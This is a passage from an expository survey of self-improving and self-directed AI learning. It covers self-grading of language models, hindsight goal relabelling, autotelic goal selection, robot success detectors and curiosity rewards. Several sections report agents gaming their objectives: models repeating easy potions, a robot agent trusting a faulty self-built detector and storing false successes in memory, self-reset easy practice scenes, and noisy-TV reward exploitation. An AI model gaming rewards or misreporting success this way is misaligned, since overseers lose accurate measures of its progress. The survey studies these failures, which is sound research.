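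Some newer systems have kept improving for longer. *R-Diverse*, which aims for more varied problems, was still gaining at round 5. *J-Zero* (2026), which adds a judge that learns alongside the other two roles, was still improving at round 10, while R-Zero and G-Zero peaked at round 2 in the same comparison. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) mixes in a little human data. An 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.9 to 55.1 with 1% of the data and to 56.7 with 5%.

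### Comparison with an answer key

A model that improves by grading itself might have improved more with correct grades. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured the difference on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver must work out who is which from their statements. Each puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

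The model wrote several answers to each puzzle, judged each one several times, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had usually judged correct over those usually judged wrong. In a more elaborate version, it also criticized its answers and revised them. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy on answers sorted using the true solutions. All training puzzles in the table had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

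| Gemma 3 model (billions of parameters) | Before training | Own judgements | Own judgements with revision | True solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The smallest model gained almost nothing from self-grading. The middle model gained nearly two-thirds as much as it did from training on true solutions, and the largest, with revision, came within a point of the version trained on true solutions. That last comparison slightly favors self-grading, because the version trained on true solutions did not revise its answers. The figures for self-grading without revision also use whichever cut-off for "usually judged correct" gave the best test score. With the worst cut-off, the largest model did not improve, and a developer without an answer key might not have known which cut-off to choose.

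Three rounds of self-grading brought the middle model to 44.1%, while one round of self-grading followed by one with the true solutions brought it to 53.2%. On mathematics problems without easily checked answers, self-grading made less difference, raising the same model's score on a standard test from 75.8% to 77.4%.

### Whether a closed loop can add information

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a general reason to expect a limit. Let $X$ be the facts that the model is supposed to learn and $Z_t$ the model after round $t$. The model generates training data from what it already holds and some random numbers, and the next model, $Z_{t+1}$, comes from that data. If nothing else enters the loop, the data-processing inequality gives

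$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

where $I(X;Z)$ measures how much someone could learn about $X$ by studying $Z$. No round can add to this, and finite samples and imperfect training make some loss likely.

The argument applies only to a closed loop. Pure agreement and confidence rewards keep the loop closed because they are calculated from the model's own output. A Python interpreter, new data from people, or a fixed judge independent of the current model would each open it.

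The usual reply is that information in this sense ignores the work needed to use it. The number 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so the factors add no information, but a person who knows the number may still have to search for them. Training can store the result of a long calculation so the model can later produce it quickly. The multiplication experiment fits this account. The model already knew enough arithmetic to get 79.1% of the answers right, and majority votes made it more reliable without teaching it a new rule.

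A model's accuracy can rise even as it loses information. If 12 of its 16 samples are right, training on the majority answer can make the model right every time while erasing whatever its other answers revealed about the alternatives. The inequality is therefore consistent with the early gains in these experiments, but it does not predict their size or when they will end.

Qi, Baby and colleagues accept a version of this reply. They describe self-training as turning a model's hidden ability to check answers into a training signal. Their results fit the sharpening account, since training made a single answer more likely to be correct but hardly changed the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer among 32 samples.

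The reply depends on the extra computation leading towards the truth, which voting does only when the model's most common answer is right. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) accepts that conservation of information sets an upper limit, and adds that a self-improving system must judge changes by something other than how well they reproduce its current output. Agreement does not meet that requirement, but some checks a model can do alone may come closer. For example, a model that multiplies 89 by 97 to confirm its factors relies on the rules of arithmetic, not on how many of its samples proposed those factors.

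## Goals and subgoals chosen by the agent

Taking the most common answer among a language model's samples can settle a word problem, but it can't establish whether a robot has shut a drawer. An agent that acts in a room, a game or a simulator pursues goals, which are states of affairs to bring about, and some agents now choose their own. A subgoal is a goal adopted as a step towards another goal. A person making tea boils water only for the tea, so the effort is wasted if there is no tea in the house. Somebody who takes up juggling for its own sake has no further goal that could show whether it was worthwhile. For either kind of goal, one can ask who decides whether the agent has reached it and who decides whether it was worth reaching.

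Hierarchical reinforcement learning builds subgoals into an agent by giving it two policies. The upper policy picks a subgoal, such as reaching a door, and the lower one picks the movements. In the usual design, the lower policy earns reward for reaching the subgoal and the upper one earns reward only from the task, so training turns the upper policy away from subgoals that do not help. In *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the upper policy is a language model that names each subgoal in words:

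$$g_h \sim \pi_{\text{LLM}}(\cdot \mid \tau_h, \omega), \qquad a_h \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_h, g_h)$$

Here $\omega$ describes the task, $\tau_h$ is the record of earlier situations and subgoals, $g_h$ is the new subgoal, and $a_h$ is the action the lower policy takes in situation $s_h$. *HERAKLES* (2025) also puts a language model above a small network. It estimates how often the network succeeds at each skill and uses these estimates to decide which skills the language model may call on.

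### Lemmas as subgoals

In mathematics, a subgoal is usually a lemma, a smaller result that helps to prove a theorem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, whose smaller version served as the starting model for Self-Guided Self-Play, learned partly from proofs that a larger model had divided into lemmas. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) asked the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V3 to plan a proof in ordinary language and write each step as a Lean statement, with a placeholder for its proof. A 7-billion-parameter model then tried to prove each step separately, using earlier steps as premises. If it proved them all, the pieces together formed a proof of the theorem.

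Suppose the theorem is that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 6 for every whole number $n$. A good plan would be to prove two lemmas, that it is divisible by 2 and that it is divisible by 3, and then combine them. Lean checks whether the model has proved each lemma, but it would also accept a proof that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 1, which is true but doesn't help prove the theorem. Only trying to complete the main proof reveals that the lemma doesn't help.

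For the first training examples, Ren and colleagues kept theorems that the small model had failed to prove in one piece but for which it had proved every step. Dividing these theorems into lemmas probably made it possible to prove them, though the extra attempts may also have helped. The researchers collected a few hundred such proofs and also used individual lemmas as practice problems. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the model wrote 32 proofs of each theorem and received a reward of 1 for each proof that Lean accepted.

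Early in this training, the researchers also penalised proofs that left out lemmas from the plan. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on complex theorems. However, the penalty gave the lemmas some value apart from their use in proving the theorem, because a shorter proof that skipped some of them would lose reward. An accepted proof shows that the plan was sufficient, but some of its lemmas may still have been unnecessary.

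The largest version of the model, with 671 billion parameters, proved 82.4% of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set with 32 attempts at each, and 88.9% with 8,192 attempts. It also solved 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, a harder collection.

### Goals reached by accident

An agent that almost never reaches its goal gets almost no useful reward. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) illustrated this with a row of $n$ bits. The agent flips one bit at a time and must turn a random starting row into a random target row within $n$ flips. It receives a reward of −1 at each step until it succeeds.

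With 40 bits there are $2^{40}$ possible rows, or about 1.1 trillion. An episode of 40 flips reaches at most 40 new rows, so the chance that random flipping hits the target is at most

$$\frac{40}{2^{40}} \approx \frac{1}{27\ \text{billion}}.$$

The solution was to treat each failure as a success at something else. Suppose a four-bit agent starts at 0000 with the target 0111, and passes through 1000, 1010 and 1110 before ending at 1100. The algorithm stores these failed steps once with the original target and again with 1100 as the target, as if the agent had been trying to get there. In the second copy, the last flip reaches the target, so the agent learns that flipping the third bit of 1110 produces 1100. Because the network takes the target as an input, what it learns about one target can help with others.

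A standard learning algorithm solved the task only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it easily solved it up to 50. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a given position. The arm's learning algorithm could not learn any of these tasks without it. Relabelling worked best with goals the agent reached later in the same episode and worst with goals drawn from anywhere in its history. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios, 2025) combined the technique with AlphaZero's search and tested it on 50 bits.

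The agent does not decide what counts as reaching a goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues supply the test

$$f_g(s) = [\,s = g\,],$$

which is 1 if the state $s$ equals the goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. For the robot arm, they replaced equality with a small permitted distance between the object and its target. They also supply a rule that turns any state into a goal that the state satisfies. Nobody cares whether the bits read 1100, so the relabelled goals also borrow their worth: practice on them is useful because it helps the agent reach the targets that the researchers set.

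A more informative reward could also be a worse standard. When the researchers rewarded the arm based on the object's distance from its target, the arm failed to learn any of the three tasks. In some runs it learned not to touch the box, probably because clumsy pushes reduced its reward.

### Agents that set one another tasks

In hindsight replay, new goals are a by-product of failure. In asymmetric self-play, which Sukhbaatar and colleagues proposed in 2017, one part of the agent sets goals deliberately. This part, called Alice, acts in the environment and then stops. The other part, Bob, must either undo what she did or repeat it from the same starting point. Alice's reward increases with the extra time Bob takes compared with her. If she moves a block in 5 steps and Bob needs 12 to put it back, her reward is based on the difference of 7. If Bob is as quick as she was, she gets no reward.

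Alice is penalized for the time she takes, so she does best with tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob. If her actions can be undone or repeated, she also cannot set an impossible task, because she has just carried it out. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the resulting goals as being at the border of what the current policy can achieve, and *cMALC-D* (2025) describes tasks that get gradually harder. A comparison of states determines whether Bob has succeeded. The researchers decided that such tasks were worth setting because they expected the practice to help with other tasks later.

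PowerPlay, which Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2013, searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It accepts the pair only if the changed solver can do the new task, which the old one could not, and can still do all the earlier ones. The search favours tasks that are quick to find and verify. The acceptance rule protects the solver against forgetting, but on its own it cannot distinguish important new tasks from trivial ones, so a solver could keep satisfying it by adding pointless skills.

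### Choosing goals by progress

Researchers call agents that set their own goals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end". Colas, Oudeyer and colleagues, in a 2022 survey of such agents, define a goal as a pair

$$g = (z_g, R_g),$$

where $z_g$ is a description of the goal and $R_g$ is an achievement function, which determines whether or how far the agent has reached it. The description might be a sentence, a picture or a list of coordinates. An agent could generate endless descriptions and still have no goals in this sense if it had no way to tell success from failure.

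Some autotelic agents learn the space from which they draw their goals. A network compresses camera images into short lists of numbers, which serve as points in that space. The agent picks a point as its goal and measures success by how close the current image's point is to it. The network therefore affects both which goals the agent can set and how it measures success. If the network discards small details, a ball in a cup and a ball beside the cup may have nearly the same numbers, and the agent will count either as success.

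Language lets agents describe many more goals, but they cannot practise them all. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built a text world called Little-Zoo, where an agent can pick up objects, grow plants with water and raise animals. A goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, and most combinations are impossible. For example, an agent cannot grow a lion if the scene has no water for the plants the process requires.

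The researchers drew 25,000 goals and allowed 500,000 episodes, or 20 per goal on average. The agent, a language model with 248 million parameters, had to find the goals it could learn among the 80% that were impossible. MAGELLAN helps it choose by predicting learning progress, the change in its success rate at a goal. A second trained copy of the model reads the goal and estimates the agent's current chance of success, $C_{\theta_t}(g)$, from recent results. MAGELLAN compares this estimate with that of an older saved version, $C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)$:

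$$\widehat{\text{ALP}}(g) = \big|\,C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)\,\big|$$

If the estimate for growing a lion has risen from 0.1 to 0.3, the score is 0.2. Mastered and impossible goals both score about 0. A goal that the agent is forgetting also scores highly, because the score is the absolute value of the change. The agent picks some goals at random, a share that falls from 100% to 20% during training, and picks the rest in proportion to their scores.

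MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90% success in every category without experts first sorting the goals into groups. The table shows how the goals were distributed and each method's error in estimating the agent's success on goals outside the training set.

| Goal type | Number among 25,000 | Error: MAGELLAN | Error: each goal tracked separately | Error: expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
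| Grow a plant | 800 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 175 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 25 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Tracking each goal separately gives no information about a new goal, so that method always predicts failure. It scored perfectly on carnivores only because its agents never learned to grow one. The version with groups defined by experts learned faster than MAGELLAN because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which the agent could easily avoid.

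The agent selects from goals that people supplied, and the environment signals whether it has succeeded. Gaven and colleagues also set the final measure, average success over all the goals. They used learning progress to try to raise that average, and compared it with other methods to test whether it did.

A goal can also be worth practising because of what it makes possible later. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, combined measured progress with a language model's forecasts of whether practising each goal now would bring any progress and how much it would help with other goals. They tested this on 256 written goals in Craftax, a survival game. The benefit ranged from slightly faster learning to larger gains that lasted to the end of training, depending on how readily the learner transferred skills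 between goals.

Without such a formula, language models may choose poorly. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), five models and 175 people chose which of six potions to try to brew over 144 rounds, then took a surprise test on all six recipes. People brewed correctly 40% of the time while learning and 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during learning, but their scores fell sharply on the test because they tended to repeat easy potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and scored almost perfectly.

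The researchers describe the repetition as a form of reward hacking. That seems harsh, since nobody had told the models that the goal was to learn every recipe. But the repetition does show that an agent's success rate on goals it chose for itself may be a poor measure of how much it has learned. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the drop in test scores. All five models are now well behind the leading ones.

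Newer agents write their own goals instead of choosing them from a list. The robot agent in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) proposes play tasks based on the objects it sees. It favours new tasks that it expects to complete about half the time. But *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) points out that an agent's implementation or written instructions always limit its goals, even when the instructions are as vague as a request to maximise its creative impact.

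### Detecting success

Outside simulators, achievement functions aren't available automatically. Many robot systems therefore use a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to judge from a recording whether an attempt succeeded. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot judges each attempt by comparing images from before and after it, then uses these judgments to choose recently failed tasks more often. People wrote the list of tasks, but an error in a judgment affects both what the robot learns and what it practises next.

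*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and of failures that a detector recognises, so guessing scores 0.50. The best detector averaged 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. Detectors did well when they only had to see which object had moved. On assembly tasks that depended on whether parts had made contact, none scored above 0.60. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to report success.

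Better results on a single dataset may not carry over. *I-FailSense* (2025) reports 89% accuracy on one set of robot failures, but a detector from the same team scored 0.50 on average in Navasardyan and colleagues' tests. *TOPReward* (2026) reports that its score would rank a random successful attempt above a random failed one 96.5% of the time, based on 279 attempts from one benchmark. That is a strong result, but ranking attempts is easier than setting a cut-off that separates success from failure on new robots and tasks.

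False successes and false failures do different amounts of harm. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both from a leading robotics model, which awarded full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel when the robot was still holding it in the air, and only 2 out of 5 for opening a drawer that the robot had opened. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), researchers deliberately added errors to a success detector's verdicts. Errors in 10% of verdicts did no harm, but at higher rates false successes hurt performance much more than false failures, probably because the robot moved on to its next command too soon. Each error was independent of the others, so a detector that missed a success could correct itself a moment later, whereas a real detector might repeat the same mistake.

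False successes matter most for goals that an agent rarely reaches. On AndroidWorld, a test in which agents operate phone apps, *VeriCUA* (2026) found that a vision-language judge passed 69.7% of successful attempts and 15.4% of failed ones. If an agent's true success rate is $p$, the rate that this judge would measure is

$$m = 0.697\,p + 0.154\,(1-p) = 0.154 + 0.543\,p.$$

At a true success rate of 50%, about 18% of the passes would be false. At 10%, two-thirds of them would be false, and an impossible goal would appear to succeed 15% of the time. These errors affect learning progress less, because subtracting one measured rate from another removes the constant 0.154. A real gain of 10 percentage points would appear as 5.4, and an impossible goal would show no progress. But this holds only if the judge's error rates stay the same. If the agent gets better at producing failures that look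 like successes, the measured rate will rise, and the increase will look like learning.

*VeriCUA*'s own system inspects the app before checking the result and can decline to give a verdict. It wrongly passed 7.7% of failed attempts and reached a verdict on 82% of all attempts.

### Practice without a judge

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot benchmark, shows how much harm a success detector's mistakes can do when an agent also sets its own goals. Language-model agents wrote control programs for simulated robots. In one condition, they received neither instructions nor verdicts during practice. They proposed their own tasks and built their own success detectors. A separate judge, with its own tests, later scored the programs on tasks the agents had not seen.

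Researchers saved one agent's general program at four points during practice and tested each version on the same 44 tasks. The success rate rose from 15.5% to 31.6%, and on twelve scenes where the agent had never practised, it rose from 5.8% to 22.5%.

In another run, the agent built a detector for whether it had placed an object correctly and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Only three of these had failed, and in all three nothing had moved, so the agent had no example of an object that moved but ended up in the wrong place. The detector later reported success in 699 attempts, and 637 of those reports (91%) were wrong. Because the agent stopped each attempt when the detector reported success, it did not try to grasp the object again in those 637 cases. The agent also recorded the detector's results in its memory as fact, and they carried over to later sessions. No result during practice could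 have led the agent to question the detector. The run scored 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two others with the same setup. Runs of this kind vary widely, so the detector may not account for the whole difference.

Some designers try to prevent this by restricting the goals. *ProactiveVLA* (2026) instructs its robot to begin with tasks that have exactly one visible result, such as opening a drawer, and to store a memory only after a check confirms success. The agent therefore chooses goals partly because they are easy to verify, which makes its memories more reliable but steers it away from results that a camera cannot show. By contrast, the judge in *DAEDALUS* (2026) is instructed to fail an attempt only on clear evidence and otherwise to "give competent solutions the benefit of the doubt". This could add to the tendency to report success that Navasardyan and colleagues found in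 robot detectors.

Tests that people write can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot episodes, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

Accurate verdicts are not enough if the agent controls its own practice conditions. On physical robots, Wang and colleagues used an external evaluator and usually ended practice after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that mark, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes arranged by a person, and two succeeded in only four each. The agents had reset the practice scenes themselves and rarely created difficult ones. In a task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, only 10 of one agent's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with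 6 of the person's 10 scenes.

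## Curiosity as a reward

An agent that sets its own goals needs a way to detect whether it has reached them, and the detectors that robots use are often wrong. Curiosity rewards avoid this problem because they do not require goals. In the usual design, the agent predicts its next observation, and a program calculates the reward by comparing that prediction with what the agent then observes.

Designers often add this reward to an ordinary one. At each time step $t$ the agent then receives

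$$r_t = r^e_t + r^i_t$$

where $r^e_t$ is the extrinsic reward, which comes from the task, and $r^i_t$ is the intrinsic reward, which depends only on the agent's own experience. The intrinsic reward matters most when the task rarely pays. In a maze that pays 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere, an intrinsic reward can draw the agent into rooms it has not seen.

The simplest intrinsic reward is based on visit counts. If an agent has been in state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, it might earn $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$, which is 1 for the first visit and 0.1 for the hundredth. Counting works poorly with camera images because they rarely repeat exactly. Prediction errors are a common substitute, since they tend to be large in unfamiliar situations and to shrink with experience.

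### Prediction error

An agent that tried to predict every pixel of an image could spend its time watching leaves in a breeze, because it could never predict where each leaf would be. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) use this example in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* to argue that the agent should predict a summary of the image that omits such details.

Their agent learns the summary with neural networks. The first compresses the image $s_t$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s_t)$, called its features. The second, $g$, takes the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them:

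$$\hat a_t = g\big(\phi(s_t), \phi(s_{t+1})\big)$$

Training adjusts both networks until the guess $\hat a_t$ usually matches the real action $a_t$. The features therefore tend to keep whatever the agent's actions change, and they have no need to keep the leaves. A third network, $f$, predicts the next features from the current features and the action. The curiosity reward is proportional to its squared error:

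$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert f(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

The double bars mean that the program squares the difference for each feature and adds up the results, and $\eta$ sets the size of the reward. With two features and $\eta = 1$, an agent that predicts (0.2, 0.5) and observes (0.2, 0.9) earns half of 0.4², or 0.08. The reward shrinks as $f$ gets better at predicting what the action does.

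With this reward and no game score, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* However, the features can leave out too much. Pathak and colleagues wanted them to include anything that could affect the agent, such as a car driven by someone else, but the agent may be able to infer its own actions without information about the car.

### The noisy television

An agent that ignores the leaves can still be distracted by randomness that it causes itself. Suppose it can toss a fair coin, with heads recorded as 1 and tails as 0. Its best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. If the reward equals the squared error, the agent receives a total reward of 250 for a thousand tosses and learns nothing from them. A light switch that the agent does not yet understand also starts with an error of 0.25, but that error falls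 to zero once the agent learns what the switch does. After that, the agent gets more reward from tossing the coin than from using the switch. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which an agent cannot stop watching a television that shows static.

One solution is to reward improvement in prediction instead of error. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose PowerPlay searches for new tasks, built curious systems around prediction error in 1990 and changed to improvement in 1991. Suppose the agent at first predicts 0.9 for heads. Its average squared error is

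$$\tfrac12(1-0.9)^2 + \tfrac12(0-0.9)^2 = 0.41.$$

As the agent learns that the coin is fair, its average prediction error falls to 0.25. The agent receives a total reward of 0.16 for this improvement, and further tosses bring no reward on average.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives the idea a more general form. The agent stores its whole history and looks for regularities that allow it to describe that history in fewer bits. In the simplest version, the reward is the number of bits saved:

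$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\, h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\, h(\le t+1)\big)$$

Here $h(\le t+1)$ is everything the agent has observed, done and received as reward up to time $t+1$. The compressor is $p(t)$ before the latest learning and $p(t+1)$ after it, and $C$ is the number of bits each one needs to encode the history. If the old compressor needs 1,000 bits and the new one needs 940, the reward is 60. Both have to encode the same history, because otherwise a stretch of experience that is easy to compress would look like progress. An agent in a dark room soon gets no reward because its observations are already as simple as they can be, and an agent watching static gets none because no compressor can shorten random noise.

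Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, classified rewards of this kind. According to a summary in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, one group depends on how well the agent can model its surroundings, and the reward may be proportional to the improvement in its predictions. A simple version for an activity $i$ is

$$LP_i(t) = \bar e_i(t-N) - \bar e_i(t)$$

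where $\bar e_i(t)$ is the average recent prediction error at time $t$ and $N$ is the number of steps between the two measurements. MAGELLAN makes a similar comparison when it chooses goals, but with success rates in place of errors.

Progress is harder to measure than error because the program must compare the predictor's current version with an earlier one. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no computationally feasible way to do this. Researchers have also not settled on one definition of progress. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that several algorithms count as measuring learning progress, and that the approach is optimal only under specific assumptions.

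Rewarding progress does not guarantee that the agent learns anything useful, either. An agent that explored one randomly generated maze after another could keep improving its predictions within each maze, even if nothing it learned helped with the next.

Empowerment, another intrinsic reward, measures how much an agent can influence what it will observe. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry to its later observations. An agent that can reliably reach any one of four distinguishable places has 2 bits of empowerment, while one whose actions all lead to the same result has none.

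### Playing without the score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The agents never received the score. They also received no signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal what the designers want. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent rewarded only for each moment it stays alive can score well.

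The researchers used the scores afterwards to measure how well the agents had played. Agents using features learned in Pathak and colleagues' way outscored a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from an untrained network did so in 70%. Outscoring a random agent is a weak test, but in some games the curious agents came close to agents trained on the score. In *Breakout*, a player hits a ball into bricks, which disappear and leave more complicated patterns. Losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so a curious agent can earn more reward by staying alive. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels.

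Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity fits these games because designers arrange them to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the agents benefited from the designers' judgment even without seeing the score. In a few games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents did worse than random ones.

The researchers also built the noisy television, in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last room. Without the television, agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents with a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television and an action that changed the channel at random slowed learning drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the reward after much longer training. Learned features do not necessarily help here, because a new picture is useful for guessing the agent's action: it shows that the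 agent has just changed the channel.

### Random network distillation

A cheaper solution than measuring progress is to give the agent a prediction problem with no randomness in it. In random network distillation, one network $f$ starts with random parameters and never changes. It turns each observation $x$ into a list of numbers, and a second network $\hat f$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, learns to produce the same list. The reward is the squared difference:

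$$r^i = \big\lVert \hat f(x;\theta) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

The numbers are arbitrary, but $\hat f$ matches them better on observations like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates something new. The coin is no longer a problem, because $\hat f$ receives the observation after the coin has landed and only has to learn one list of numbers for heads and another for tails. Once it has learned both, further tosses produce almost no reward. A screen of static is harder because every image is new, so the reward falls only if $\hat f$ matches the numbers well on images it has not trained on.

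In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. *Montezuma's Revenge* was the best known, because a player must collect keys and avoid traps for hundreds of steps between rewards. The table gives average scores for agents that received the game's rewards, with or without a curiosity reward. Agents in the third column earned the curiosity reward for errors in predicting the next observation.

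| Game | Random network distillation | No curiosity reward | Next-observation error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |

The researchers believed theirs was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Even without the game's rewards, their agents consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. In *Pitfall!*, however, no method found any positive reward.

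In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a curiosity reward for errors in predicting the next observation did more harm than good. The agent ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not know whether its next step would take it through, so the doorway unintentionally acted as a noisy television and kept producing reward.

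An agent trained with random network distillation often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull once it had collected the game rewards it could reliably get. Burda and colleagues suggest that the jumps continued to earn curiosity reward because such dangerous moments were rare in the agent's experience.

The method also failed to encourage long-term planning. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key opens one door. To finish the level, the agent must save two keys for the last two doors and pass up the immediate reward for opening nearer ones. The curiosity reward gave the agent too little incentive to do this, and it rarely found the strategy.

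### Curiosity in reasoning models

A language model learning mathematics is like an agent in a maze. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that usually only the final answer earns a reward, so the model gets no guidance on the steps in between. The survey lists several ways to make a model try more varied reasoning, including curiosity, rewarding the model for keeping its token probabilities spread out, and giving it problems in order of difficulty.

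Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add two curiosity bonuses to the reward for a correct answer. The first uses the perplexity of a response, which measures how unlikely the model was to write it:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave token $t$ after writing the earlier ones. The perplexity is about 1.1 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 2 if every token had a probability of 0.5.

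If two wrong responses have perplexities of 1.1 and 2, neither gets any reward for correctness, but the first gets a smaller bonus because the model was more confident in it. Training therefore discourages the first more strongly. If both responses are right, the less expected one gets more reward, which helps keep the model from settling on a single method. Dai and colleagues derive both effects in a theoretical analysis.

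The second bonus comes from the critic, a network that estimates how much reward a response will receive. Dai and colleagues give the critic several outputs that each estimate the reward, and use the variance among these estimates as the bonus. Estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.05, while four estimates of 0.5 have a variance of zero. High variance suggests that the critic was trained on few similar responses. The researchers also connect this bonus mathematically to counting visits.

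They also identify what they call calibration collapse in ordinary training with checkable rewards. A well-calibrated model is right more often when it is more confident, and a model that loses this property may be as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers.

The perplexity bonus is the reverse of Intuitor's reward for confidence, but Dai and colleagues also keep the reward for correct answers. That reward must outweigh the bonus. Random characters have very high perplexity, so a model could otherwise earn reward by writing gibberish, much as an agent earns it by tossing a coin.

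*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) instead encourages differences between whole responses. It supports this approach partly with a strong positive correlation between the diversity of a model's responses and its reasoning ability. This correlation does not establish that diversity improves reasoning, since a more capable model may also know more ways to solve a problem.

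### Whether prediction needs a further standard

A curious agent chooses which experiences to seek, and when it predicts the next observation, that observation shows whether the prediction was right. This is a better check than agreement among a model's own samples, because the agent's confidence doesn't affect the outcome of, for example, a fair coin toss.

However, the observations test only the agent's predictions, not the designer's rule that better prediction deserves a reward. If an agent did nothing but learn the patterns on wallpaper, its errors would fall as the rule requires, and none of its observations would show that this was a poor use of its time. Random network distillation does not test beliefs about the world either, because the agent is predicting the output of a network with random parameters.

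Schmidhuber defends the rule by arguing that nobody needs to supply prediction as a separate standard. A short explanation of the past usually reflects a regularity that will continue, so any intelligent system with future goals has a reason to look for such explanations. Newton's law of gravity, for example, helps with both building a bridge and launching a satellite. He adds that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would discover curiosity by itself wherever it was useful, but he thinks designers should build it in to save real agents the time.

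In *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Oudeyer (2018) argues that curiosity is especially helpful when rewards are rare or misleading. If a maze has small rewards along a dead end, an agent that follows them may never find the exit. A curious agent may ignore them and learn a range of skills that later help it get out. He also says curiosity plays a key role in learning models of the world.

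These arguments make a good case for giving an agent some interest in prediction, but they do not establish which predictions a limited agent should work on. A sailor and a watchmaker need to predict different things, but the compression formula gives every saved bit the same value, wherever it comes from. Schmidhuber says he assumes compression is good "a priori" and sets aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

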